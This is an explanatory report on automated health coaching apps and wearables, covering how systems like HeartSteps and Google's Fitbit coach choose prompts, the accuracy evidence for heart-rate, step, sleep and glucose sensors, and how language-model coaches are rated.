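# Automated health coaching that senses, infers and intervenes: evidence, oversight, transparency and liability

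## How an automated health coach works and what has to be shown about it

Automated health coaching is software that measures a person through a phone or wearable device, infers something about their state ("has barely moved since lunch", "glucose rising") and sends advice to match. The coaching is closed-loop if the software also measures how the person responds and uses that response to choose the next piece of advice. A closely related design in health research is the just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that uses current data to decide whether, when and how to prompt a person. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* explains that this design depends on phones and sensors because a person's state can change quickly and far from any clinic.

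Such coaches are already ordinary consumer products. Google, which owns the Fitbit brand of wrist trackers, opened a public preview of its Health Coach to US subscribers in late October 2025 (Patel and Thng, *How we are building the personal health coach*, 2025). More than 500,000 users gave feedback during the preview (Charlston, *Google Health Coach is coming to New Zealand*, 2026), which shows wide use but is not evidence that the coach benefits users. On 19 May 2026 Google began selling the coach worldwide to owners of eligible Fitbit and Pixel watches, at $9.99 a month. It draws on sleep, workouts, food logs, menstrual cycle, location and weather, plus medical records for US users who choose to sync them. It sends nudges without being asked, and it adjusts its daily suggestions to the user's progress and readiness to exercise.

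### One walking prompt, start to finish

Google has published only an outline of its coach. HeartSteps is a simpler, academic phone app that works with a Fitbit and tries to get inactive people to walk, and its designers have described nearly every part of it. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a year-long study of HeartSteps in 96 overweight, sedentary, otherwise healthy adults.

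A HeartSteps participant picks five times a day, such as three in the afternoon, for the software to choose whether to intervene and with what. These times are called decision points. A tracker counts the participant's steps minute by minute and passes the counts to the HeartSteps server. At each decision point, the software first checks whether the participant is available. It sends nothing if the person has walked more than 250 steps in the last hour or more than 2,000 in the last two, if another prompt went out within the hour, or if the phone is offline. For a related trial, *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) also counts participants as unavailable when their sensors suggest driving. The system treats anyone who passes these checks as free to walk, even if they are in a meeting or have a sore knee, because no sensor detects either.

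If the participant passes, the software decides at random whether to send a message, using a probability it has calculated for this person in this setting. The message is a short suggestion to walk, tailored to the time of day, the weather and whether the person is at home, at work or elsewhere. The tracker then counts steps over the next 30 minutes. This count is the proximal outcome, the short-term effect a message aims at. Overnight, an algorithm uses the day's results to update the probabilities for later decisions. If this participant walks after prompts at home on Saturday mornings but not after weekday prompts at the office, the software sends more of the first and fewer of the second.

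The distal outcome is the lasting health result the programme is meant to produce. For a walking coach, that might be weight or blood pressure a year later. It can differ greatly from the proximal outcome. In the smoking programme used as an example in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, the proximal outcome is whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour, and the distal outcome is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

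HeartSteps also sends prompts to interrupt sitting. Every five minutes the watch checks whether the wearer has taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. An inactive person can trigger the algorithm this way over a hundred times a day, so the designers limited these messages to an average of 2.5 a day and had the software spread them over the hours when it predicts the person will be sitting. The proximal outcome for these prompts is how soon the person gets up. The systematic review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* found that decision points in such programmes ranged from once a minute to once a day.

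JustWalk, a study run on the HeartSteps app, inferred more about the user. Its protocol, *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, defines the right moment to intervene by need (how the day's steps compare with the goal, given the hour), opportunity (an algorithm estimates an 80% chance that the person could walk in the next three hours) and receptivity (which depends partly on how many notifications the person has already had).

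### What chooses the message

The oldest way to choose is a fixed rule. HeartSteps sets each weekly exercise goal at last week's minutes of moderate or vigorous activity plus 20, up to 150. Someone who does 60 minutes gets a goal of 80, which drops to 30 if they catch flu and do only 10 minutes the next week. Participants can overrule the goal. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* describes a coach for people with type 2 diabetes that applies if-then rules to their answers to short phone questionnaires, and sends a stock text message if they skip the questionnaire. Anyone can read such rules and predict the next output. But the designer must know the right rule beforehand, and Liao and colleagues argue that theories of behaviour are often too immature to supply it.

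Reinforcement learning is the alternative HeartSteps uses for its walking prompts. It is a method by which software learns from rewards, here the user's responses, which action to take. The action is to send or not to send. The reward is the logarithm of the step count in the following half hour. In the algorithm of Liao and colleagues, a prompt goes out with probability

$$\Pr\{f(s)^\top\beta > \eta(x)\}, \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

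The vector $f(s)$ describes the current situation, with features such as location and recent steps, and $\beta$ holds the weights that turn those features into a predicted gain from sending a message rather than staying silent. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and recomputes it every night. $\eta(x)$ estimates how much one more message will reduce later responses. It depends on $x$, the recent dose of messages, which shrinks by 5% at every decision point and rises by 1 if a message has gone out since the previous decision point. With five decision points a day, a message's contribution to $x$ halves in under three days.

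In a hypothetical case, the predicted gain from a prompt is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the penalty for prompting is 0.1, the gain exceeds it with probability 84%, and a prompt is likely. After a week of heavy messaging, the penalty might be 0.2, and the probability would be 50%. More data reduce the standard deviation and move the probability towards 0 or 1, but the designers kept the probability of prompting away from both extremes so that there would always be some prompted and some unprompted moments to compare.

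Reinforcement learning is hard to use on people because it has to try things out. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a racing-game agent that trained entirely in simulation, where crashes did no harm. A coach that tries out too many bad prompts annoys its user, who deletes it. HeartSteps therefore started from the results of an earlier 42-day study of 37 people. The algorithm also learns to improve only what the reward measures, such as steps in the next half hour.

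In a language-model coach, a large language model writes the advice from the user's data and questions. Patel and Thng describe Google's as a team of software agents. One holds the conversation and directs the others, one fetches and analyses the data, writing code if necessary, and one covers a field such as fitness and builds the plans. To answer "Do I get better sleep after exercising?", the system checks what recent data exist, picks a measure of sleep, compares the relevant days, and then compares the result with the user's own baseline and population figures. This makes it far more flexible than HeartSteps but much harder to check in advance. JustWalk picked its notifications from a library of 50 messages, which a doctor could read quickly. No one can read everything a language model will write before it writes it, so its makers have to rate samples of its answers instead. Patel and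 Thng also name no measured response, comparable to the half-hour step count, for judging whether a given nudge worked.

One product can combine all of these, using a rule to set the goal, a learning algorithm to choose the timing and a language model to write the wording. Evidence about one part does not show whether the others work.

### Tracking, persuading and acting on the body

Wearable health products that do very different things are often sold together and described in the same terms. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, warn against treating wearables, the digital measures taken from them and closed-loop devices as interchangeable, and the same caution is useful for automated health coaches.

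A tracking device measures and stores data, and perhaps displays it. A coaching system also gives advice, which affects the body only if the person acts on it. The boundary between the two is blurry, since a Fitbit that displays fireworks when the wearer reaches the daily step goal is already nudging a little. A control system acts on the body directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes such systems in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers of devices that use sensor readings to adjust a bodily variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance. Examples include automated insulin delivery and a ventilator that sets its own oxygen level. Engineers usually mean this kind of machine by "closed loop", although coaching also forms a loop, which the person completes by deciding to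 act on the advice.

A person decides whether to act on a coach's message, so a coach can safely make some mistakes that an insulin pump can't. If a tracker misses a run, the runner gets a pointless message and ignores it. If a glucose sensor reads too high and a pump responds, the extra insulin is already under the skin. But most of the coach's benefit can also be lost if people don't act on its messages.

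Software that recommends an insulin dose for the patient to inject falls between a coach that persuades and a pump that delivers insulin automatically. If the patient follows a wrong recommendation, it does about as much harm as a pump's error, and the patient's choice protects against this only if they check the dose. The FDA lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the hazards that automation creates. It also asks makers to plan a fallback mode, the state a device enters when it detects a fault. An easy fallback for a coach is to send nothing. HeartSteps, for example, sends no prompt about sitting when it has no working connection to the watch face.

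### The chain of claims

A maker who sells a coach by promising better health is making six claims, even if the advertising states only that promise. The claims for the walking prompt are as follows.

1. The measurement is right. The step count has to agree with a reference standard, the best available measurement, such as an observer counting steps on video. Liao and colleagues note that stray hand movements add noise to wrist counts. Spruijt-Metz and colleagues warn that Fitbit's battery-saving heart-rate sensing can misjudge minutes of moderate exercise.
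2. The inference is right. Fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes usually means sitting. It can also mean lifting weights, and a flawless step counter would not tell the two apart.
3. The advice is right for this person. A brisk walk suits most sedentary adults and is a bad idea for someone with new chest pain. The HeartSteps participants were 18 to 65 and able to exercise, so their results can't vouch for the same prompt in a frail 80-year-old.
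4. The person acts on it, and would not have done so anyway. People walk at half past three without any help from software, which is why HeartSteps withholds prompts at random and compares. Its logs record whether someone tapped a notification; they miss a glance at the lock screen.
5. Health improves. The walk at three may simply replace the walk at six. Effects also wear off, and the first HeartSteps study found strong evidence that the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer people stayed in it.
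6. Rare harms come to light, and someone stops them.

Proving one link does not prove the next, because each can fail in its own way. Zahran and colleagues give two examples from hospital software that raises an alarm when a brain scan looks urgent. In a randomized trial across four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries, combined with a secure messaging system for the team, cut the time to treatment by 11 minutes, but the trial did not establish that patients recovered better. In a prospective test, a tool for detecting brain bleeds did not speed up the reading of scans. Both alarms were accurate, and accuracy testing could not have shown which would speed up care.

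The losses at each step of a coach multiply. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the "sedentary" inference is right nine times in ten, the advice suits 95% of those people, and one in ten of them walks because of the prompt. Then about 8.6 prompts in a hundred work as intended. Perfecting the inference raises that to 9.5, while doubling the share of people who respond raises it to about 17. A company can therefore publish excellent sensor studies for years while improving the coach's results only slightly.

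Much research stops before measuring health outcomes. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* reports a two-week test with older people affected by cognitive decline, in which a chatbot suggested an activity and asked in the evening whether the person had done it. The answers provide a self-reported proximal outcome. The researchers measured no distal outcome, which is reasonable for an early test, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's health or quality of life improved.

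A trial of a whole programme can show that health improved without showing that the sensing helped, since daily reminders at random times might have worked as well. JustWalk addresses this by comparing prompts that meet all three of its conditions with prompts that meet only two and with prompts sent at random, to test whether inference works better than no inference.

Trials of this size can hardly test the sixth claim. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a study of 96 people has about a 1% chance of including even one case, but there would be about 50 cases among half a million users. To find and stop such harms, the company needs a way for users and doctors to report them and someone with the authority to switch the feature off.

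How much of the chain a maker should prove before release depends on what the software can do unaided. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-centered wearable biosensors for personalized rehabilitation*, argue that the evidence should grow with autonomy, from monitoring that a clinician reviews up to stimulation that adapts by itself. They would judge any sensor by whether its reading changes a decision and whether that decision improves something the patient cares about. By that test, even an exact step count is worth little if it doesn't lead to a better decision.

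### Transparent to whom

People ask for these systems to be transparent and often mean incompatible things, because the user, the clinician and the investigator need different information.

The user needs to know what the device sensed, why the advice appeared, and how certain the software's inference is. A walking prompt could provide much of this with one added line, such as "Your watch has counted 90 steps in the last 40 minutes." Few programmes do this; in the systematic review of just-in-time programmes, one study explained in the prompt why the prompt had appeared. Language-model coaches add a new difficulty, because a model can generate a fluent reason for any recommendation, whether or not that reason contributed to it. Stored conversations can also affect advice. *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (Bhatia, 2026) complains that the AI in Google's app "remembers too much" and gives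 users too little control over their data. A remark about a sore ankle in May could be shaping a plan in August, and a user who can't inspect the memory has no way to find out.

A clinician responsible for the patient needs to see which rule or target is in force, how the patient has been responding, how confident the software is, and when it stopped or changed mode. The FDA names "lack of operational transparency" as a hazard in its own right, and warns that people who only supervise a machine can lose track of both the machine and the patient. Jia and colleagues want systems to show their confidence and, when the signal becomes unreliable, to adapt less, ask for a clinician's review or enter a safe state. A consumer coach may have no clinician monitoring it, in which case nobody receives this information.

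Researchers and regulators need the system's versions, its data and a record of changes. HeartSteps serves them well by saving the probability behind every random choice, so researchers can check afterwards whether the learning algorithm did its job. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling on data from 91 HeartSteps users to test whether the algorithm had really adapted to individuals. Participants see only a suggestion to go for a walk, so the transparency available to researchers and regulators doesn't extend to them.

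Commercial coaches pose a harder problem because they keep changing. Google improved its sleep-tracking algorithm during the preview, before the worldwide launch, and Li (2026), in *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*, reported a further improvement to sleep tracking in October. The coach's advice relies on sleep data, so a study of the May product tested something that has since changed somewhat. Unless the company records which version gave which advice on which readings, nobody can tell whether the old result still holds, and an investigator looking into an injury can't reconstruct why the coach sent the message.

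## Studies of sensor and inference accuracy

The first two claims in the chain are that the sensor measures accurately and that the software infers the right state from the measurement. They are the easiest to test, since a researcher needs only a few dozen volunteers for an hour or a night each.

### How a method-comparison study works

In a method-comparison study, the device and the reference standard measure the same people at the same time, and the researchers compare the paired readings. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. Sixty-two adults each spent a night at Antwerp University Hospital wearing two to four consumer devices while technicians recorded polysomnography, a laboratory sleep recording of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. One technician then labelled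 every 30-second epoch of each night as awake, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. The researchers compared these labels, epoch by epoch, with each device's recordings.

For a quantity such as minutes of sleep, the two main results are the bias and the limits of agreement:

$$\text{bias}=\bar d,\qquad \text{limits of agreement}=\bar d\pm 1.96\,s_d$$

Here $d$ is the device's reading minus the reference reading for one person, and $\bar d$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of those differences. About 95% of individual differences should fall between the limits. The Antwerp results for total sleep time were as follows.

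| Device | Usable nights / nights attempted | Bias (minutes) | Limits of agreement (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | 37 / 45 | +6 | −125 to +137 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 / 43 | +11 | −70 to +93 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 / 35 | +20 | −38 to +78 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 / 45 | +24 | −101 to +150 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 / 43 | +38 | −83 to +160 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 / 41 | +40 | −93 to +172 |

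The Fitbit Sense has the smallest bias, which was not statistically significantly different from zero, but on any single night it could be off by two hours in either direction. A coach that decides each morning whether to suggest a rest day depends on single nights, so the Apple Watch would probably be a better choice despite its larger bias. Software can subtract a constant 20-minute error but can't correct errors that vary unpredictably from night to night.

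Some studies report the mean absolute error, which ignores whether a reading was too high or too low. Dividing each error by the reference value and averaging the results gives a percentage that glucose researchers call the mean absolute relative difference. If a sensor reads 90 and 220 when the blood values are 100 and 200, it is 10% off both times, so its mean absolute relative difference is 10%.

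For yes-or-no inferences, sensitivity is the share of true cases a device detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly identifies. All six Antwerp devices recognized more than 90% of sleep epochs as sleep, but only 29% to 52% of waking epochs as waking. The high sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because participants were asleep for nearly nine-tenths of the time between falling asleep and getting up, so a device that always reported sleep would have been right nearly 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The devices scored between 0.21 and 0.53 on distinguishing sleep stages.

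### What wrist devices measure well and badly

Wearables are strongest at measuring heart rate. Wrist devices do this by photoplethysmography, which shines light into the skin and reads the pulse from the light that returns. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) compared wearables with a chest strap while 28 healthy adults pedaled a stationary bicycle for 40 minutes. The Apple Watch Series 8 had no bias and limits of agreement of about 2 beats per minute either way. The Garmin vivosmart 5's limits were within about 4 beats. For the SlateSafety BAND V2, an armband for monitoring workers, they ran from 7 beats too low to 8 too high, although its readings correlated with the chest strap's at 0.99. Correlation only shows that two series rise and fall together, so these studies also report limits of agreement.

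*PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) found mean absolute errors of 2.5 to 3.9 beats per minute for four watches tested on 58 people, who were also cycling. Both teams chose cycling because it keeps the wrist still, unlike running or housework. *Apple Watch Heart Rate Accuracy* (Zych, 2026), a software company's summary of a University College Dublin meta-analysis of 82 studies, gives limits of about 7 beats per minute either way for the Apple Watch, roughly three times as wide as those found during cycling. An error of that size hardly matters when an automated coach is judging whether a run was moderate or vigorous. It can matter when a rule triggers at exactly 100 beats per minute, as Kostrna and colleagues point out.

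Measures that software derives from the pulse are less reliable than heart rate itself. Stress and readiness scores often rely on heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats. In a study of 78 people, *Validity of Heart Rate Variability Measured with Apple Watch Series 6* reports errors of 1% to 6% for heart rate, depending on the condition, and 31% to 93% for the beat-interval figures used to assess variability. The watch also failed to capture data in 3% to 44% of attempts. A study showing that a watch measures heart rate accurately is therefore little evidence that its stress score is accurate.

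Step counts come second to heart rate. Minsoo Kang and Ju-Pil Choe pooled 56 studies of the Apple Watch and, according to the University of Mississippi's *Study Examines How Well Wearable Tech Tracks Fitness Metrics* (2025), found average errors of 4.4% for heart rate, 8.2% for steps and 28% for energy expenditure. An 8% error on an 8,000-step day is about 650 steps, which is tolerable for a daily goal. But the average hides slow walkers. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, gathered 42 earlier reviews and found that accuracy fell for older people, for overweight people and at slow gaits. One older Fitbit model recorded no steps at all from people walking at 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. Under HeartSteps' rule of fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes, someone recovering from a stroke could walk a corridor for ten minutes at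 that pace and then get a message suggesting they stand up. (Kaplan and colleagues searched the literature in February 2023, so their evidence is mostly about devices that shops no longer sell.)

A closed loop can make such an error worse. Zych notes that the Apple Watch counts steps less accurately when the wearer is pushing a pushchair. If the watch misses the steps of a parent who takes a pushchair for a walk after each afternoon prompt, a learning algorithm will classify the prompts as ineffective and stop sending them.

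Smartwatch estimates of energy expenditure are inaccurate enough that a coach should probably not state them as a number. On a workout that burns 400 kilocalories, a 28% error is 112 kilocalories, and a user who eats to replace the calories shown will carry that error into their diet. For strength training, *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* reports agreement scores of 0.02 to 0.03 between the watches' estimates and measured energy use, where 1 is perfect agreement. Heart rate in the same sessions agreed well for the best watch. Selecting the specific activity on the watch can make energy estimates much more accurate. With that setting, *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* found an average error of 13% for outdoor walking. The generic mode's error was 2.7 times as large on real-world walks,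 but the specific setting had no advantage for running.

Sleep trackers mostly err by recording people who are lying still and awake as asleep. The Garmin device in Antwerp recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after falling asleep, where polysomnography showed 42. A sleep coach relying on that figure could miss insomnia. Results also differ between laboratories. The Apple Watch Series 8 had the best kappa in Antwerp, 0.53, but *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* describes a 2023 test of 75 people in which the same model scored between 0.2 and 0.4, below two Google watches and a Samsung. The Antwerp figure rests on 20 usable nights, which may explain some of the gap. For the third-generation Oura ring, whose maker faces a lawsuit over its sleep tracking, *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity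 of 73% to 75%. The ring identified the sleep stage correctly 53% of the time.

### Who the studies leave out

The Antwerp sample had 52 men and 10 women. Mulholland and colleagues' cyclists had a mean age of 25 and no high blood pressure or heart disease, and those of Kostrna and colleagues had a mean age of 23. Accuracy figures from such young adults may not apply to an automated coach for sedentary 60-year-olds with diabetes.

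Skin tone has had more attention, partly because melanin absorbs the green light that most watches use. Mulholland and colleagues measured pigmentation with a colorimeter instead of asking people to pick a category. Darker skin raised the error only for the SlateSafety armband, and only by about 1 beat per minute across the whole range of pigmentation. Kostrna and colleagues found an error of 4.5% in people with type V skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), compared with under 3% for types III and IV. But only four participants had type V skin and none had type VI, and the team calls the finding provisional. Only three of the 42 reviews that Kaplan and colleagues collected reported any information on participants' race, so older evidence won't settle whether skin tone affects accuracy.

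Device errors also vary with the wearer's health. Kaplan and colleagues cite evidence that one Fitbit underestimated heart rate in people with cardiac conditions, and that another's sleep measurements differed more from polysomnography in people with disordered breathing. Few earlier studies had validated devices in real clinical settings, so Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on patients referred by doctors to a sleep clinic.

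### A numerical standard for glucose sensors

Most of the studies above set their own accuracy threshold or none, but US regulation sets one for glucose sensors that feed other devices. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) codified at 21 CFR 862.1355 the requirements the agency had first applied to the Dexcom G6 in 2018. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 later came to market under the same rule. An integrated monitor measures glucose in body fluid continuously or at frequent intervals and may pass its readings to an automated insulin dosing system. The manufacturer must run a clinical study that compares the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The study must cover the intended population, the measuring range and the time a person wears the sensor. In adults, the results must meet these limits.

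| Sensor reading | Within the narrow margin | Within the wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL: more than 85% | ±40 mg/dL: more than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15%: more than 70% | ±40%: more than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15%: more than 80% | ±40%: more than 99% |
| Whole range | ±20%: more than 87% | no separate limit |

Each percentage applies to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so a small study is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose 90% of a sensor's low readings fall within 15 mg/dL. With 50 readings, the lower end is about 80% and the sensor fails. With 1,000, it is about 88% and the sensor passes. These figures treat the readings as independent, which favors the maker because errors in one person's readings tend to be correlated.

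Separate rules cover some dangerous errors. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no matching blood value may be above 180 mg/dL, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when blood glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, and the same limit applies when the directions are reversed. An insulin controller acting on such a trend would adjust insulin in the wrong direction.

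The rule doesn't use the mean absolute relative difference, and an average would be a poor safety test because it can hide large errors. A sensor that is exactly right nine times in ten and 100% off the tenth time has the same 10% average error as one that is always 10% off, but only the first makes errors large enough to put someone in hospital.

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, and about 37 of them could be more than 20% out without breaching the FDA's whole-range accuracy limit. The FDA also requires controls during manufacturing, because a well-designed sensor can be badly made, but faulty glucose sensors still reached users in 2025. The label must give the sensor's accuracy in each glucose range, the rates of false and missed alerts, and how often the data have gaps.

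No comparable binding standard exists for consumer sleep or stress scores. The closest equivalent for wearables is ANSI/CTA-2065, a voluntary industry test for heart rate, which Kostrna and colleagues cite for a tolerance of 5 beats per minute or 10%. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* notes that regulators generally don't class these trackers as medical devices, and that proprietary algorithms turn the raw data into scores. A standard for sleep would be possible because polysomnography provides a shared reference, but stress has no agreed reference. Researchers can give volunteers a hard arithmetic test or ask them during the day how they feel, and a detector that does well against one may do badly against the other.

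### Why an accurate detector sends badly timed prompts

Suppose a stress detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which would look respectable in a product announcement, and that its wearer is stressed in 5% of time windows. The coach suggests a breathing exercise whenever the detector fires. Out of 1,000 windows, 50 are stressed and the detector catches 40 of them. The other 950 are calm, and it fires wrongly in 95. The share of prompts that arrive in a stressed window is

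$$\frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.10}=\frac{0.040}{0.135}\approx 30\%$$

With 15-minute windows over a 16-hour day, this wearer gets between eight and nine prompts, about six of them at calm moments. The prompts are still six times as likely to come in a stressed window as random prompts, which would do so 5% of the time. But the wearer notices the repeated prompts to breathe while they are reading, not the improvement over chance.

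Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alerts only to 34%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to 81%, so for rare states nearly all the gain comes from avoiding false alarms. With specificity still at 90%, 89% of the detector's alerts would be correct in a laboratory study that kept volunteers stressed half the time. An accuracy claim for a state detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the state was in the test.

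Real detectors have similar figures. Zych gives a pooled sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 91% for the Apple Watch's detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. If 2% of wearers had the condition, about 15% of positive results would be correct. That can be acceptable when a doctor follows up with an electrocardiogram, but a positive result alone would be a poor basis for changing someone's medication.

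Published sensitivity can also be too high for a new user. If a model was trained on some of a person's data and tested on the rest, it has already partly learned that person's patterns. *Wearable Biosensing and Machine Learning for Data-Driven Training and Coaching Support* (Madrigal-Cerezo, Domínguez-Sanz and Martín-Rodríguez, 2026) reviewed 188 publications and found the better results for adapting training in studies that tested models on separate athletes or over time. It also found overconfident predictions where the software had no information about context. A wrist sensor records much the same racing pulse before a wedding speech as on the stairs.

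### What a coach should do with bad data

Software can filter out some bad readings before they reach the detector. For example, a watch on its charger counts no steps, and software that doesn't check for skin contact will infer that the owner is very sedentary. Jia and colleagues call this kind of check signal-quality gating. They want systems to check signal quality, the model's confidence, and the person's fatigue and pain before making any automatic change, and to keep every change within limits set in advance.

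If the signal is good but the inference is doubtful, the software can abstain from prompting. Suppose the makers of the stress detector raise its threshold, so that it catches only half the stressed windows but has a specificity of 98%. In 1,000 windows it would send 44 prompts instead of 135, and 25 of them (57%) would come during a stressed window. It would also miss 15 stressed windows that it used to catch.

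Accuracy figures are also easy to misread when a device leaves some recordings unclassified. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues of patients awaiting an electric shock to restore their heart rhythm. The Apple Watch's electrocardiogram reached 94.6% sensitivity and 100% specificity when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording. Counting unclassifiable recordings as wrong lowered those figures to 66.2% and 73.4%. The watch could not classify 27.9% of first recordings, but only 1.6% remained unclassified after a physician read the tracings. Both pairs of figures are correct, but a company that publishes the first should also publish how often its device gives no answer.

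People with dark skin made up 36% of Mulholland and colleagues' sample but accounted for half of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the SlateSafety armband's. This matters little for the Apple Watch, which had only 2% of its data missing without explanation, but the figure for the armband was 20%. The team also removed outliers before calculating accuracy, and more than half of the outliers on every device came from people with dark skin. A device can therefore look equally accurate for everyone while working less often for some. Kostrna and colleagues similarly criticize watches that skip low-quality readings, because this hides the error instead of reducing it.

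What the software should do after abstaining depends on what it controls. A walking coach can go silent because the user only misses a prompt, but a user may take silence from a glucose alarm to mean that all is well. The FDA rule for integrated glucose monitors therefore prohibits gaps in sensor data long enough to stop the connected device from doing its job. When an insulin controller loses its readings, its safe state has to include alerting the patient, who can then check with a finger-prick.

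### Accuracy and benefit

An automated coach responds to changes in one person over time, but most accuracy studies don't measure such changes. Schyvens and colleagues conclude that the better trackers could follow large, lasting changes in someone's sleep. That is plausible, because a constant bias cancels out when comparing two measurements of the same person from the same device. But they recorded only one night per participant, so they did not observe any such changes.

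Participants in method-comparison studies also receive no advice. The Antwerp volunteers just slept and went home, and more polysomnography could not show whether seeing the score would lead a person to go to bed earlier or to lie awake worrying about it. Of the 42 reviews that Kaplan and colleagues collected, 35 aimed to assess accuracy, validity or reliability, and only 6 looked at whether anyone's health improved.

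## Expert ratings and outside tests of language-model coaches

No reference standard exists for a paragraph of advice, as video does for a step count. Makers of language-model coaches therefore ask people to rate sample answers, while journalists and academics have begun testing the products from outside. These ratings and tests mainly concern the third claim in the chain, that the advice is right for the person receiving it.

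### How sensor data become advice, and where errors enter

Google has published the most detail about Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chat feature that preceded its Health Coach. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes the feature and includes the sample question "Should I start going to bed earlier?"

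The software first turns this into a request for data. A language model picks the measures (perhaps bedtime and sleep duration), the period and the calculation. It must choose from fixed lists, so it can't select a measure that doesn't exist, but it can still choose last week when the user meant the last three months.

Next the software retrieves the data and calculates statistics. Some are ready-made, such as personal bests, weekday and weekend averages, and readings outside the person's usual range. For harder questions, an expanded version called Ask Coach has the model write its own code after seeing the data's layout and first few rows. This code can run without an error and still be wrong. Suppose a watch recorded seven hours of sleep on five nights and was on its charger for the other two. Code that counts the missing nights as zero gives an average of five hours, and the user gets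 advice about short sleep that they don't need.

The model then drafts the answer from the results, its standing instructions and general health knowledge. It can invent events at this step because it generates plausible text, and congratulations on a personal best are plausible in any fitness chat. Google's coach has invented a running record in this way.

Ask Coach also uses memories of earlier conversations, which it stores in shortened form, so "I love bananas" becomes "Likes bananas". Newer memories replace older ones that conflict with them, and the software ignores expired memories. Shortening could drop something important, for instance if "I can run again, but only on grass" became "Can run again".

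Safety filters apply at several points. The standing instructions cover hostile or dangerous requests, and Ask Coach declines questions that its data can't answer and explains why. But a safety filter would probably let through the advice based on the five-hour average, since telling someone to sleep more looks harmless.

### Google's SHARP ratings

Winslow and colleagues organize their ratings under five principles: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization, or SHARP. The raters answered questions such as these.

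| Principle | Question | Possible answers | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How harmful would the answer be if the user believed it and acted on it? | Four grades, from innocuous to severely harmful | Clinical |
| Helpfulness | How helpful was the answer? | Five grades, from not at all to extremely | General |
| Accuracy | Does the answer fit medical or scientific consensus? | Supported, no consensus, opposed, or no such statements | Clinical |
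| Relevance | Does it address every part of the question? | Fully, partially, not at all | General |
| Personalization | Does it use the person's stored data correctly? | Yes or no | General |

The 18 general raters were outside contractors aged 20 to 40 with at least a bachelor's degree. The 15 clinical raters were physicians and scientists, some of them Google employees, from fields including cardiology, sleep medicine and sports medicine. They judged answers to 385 questions for Insights explorer and 415 for Ask Coach. Another 19,490 questions were designed to provoke harmful answers, either openly or through innocent-looking requests.

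To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General raters without written guidelines had a median of 0.05, and those with guidelines reached 0.75. In a second experiment, raters who had only the guidelines reached 0.22, those who also had training documents 0.32, and those who practised on examples with immediate feedback 0.80.

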